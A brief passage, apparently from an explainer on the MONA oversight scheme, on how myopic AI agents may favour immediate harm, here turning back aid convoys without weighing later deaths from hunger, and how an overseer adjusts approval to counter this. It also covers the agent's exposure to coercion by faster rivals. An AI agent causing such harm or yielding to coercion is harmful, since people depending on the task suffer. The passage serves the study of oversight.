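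Myopia can make immediate harm more attractive, because the agent also ignores retaliation and any later penalty, such as one for deaths from hunger. Under MONA, the overseer can restore that penalty by subtracting the expected deaths from the approval for turning back each convoy. Myopia also leaves the agent open to coercion by faster rivals, as the slow firm is in the pricing model.
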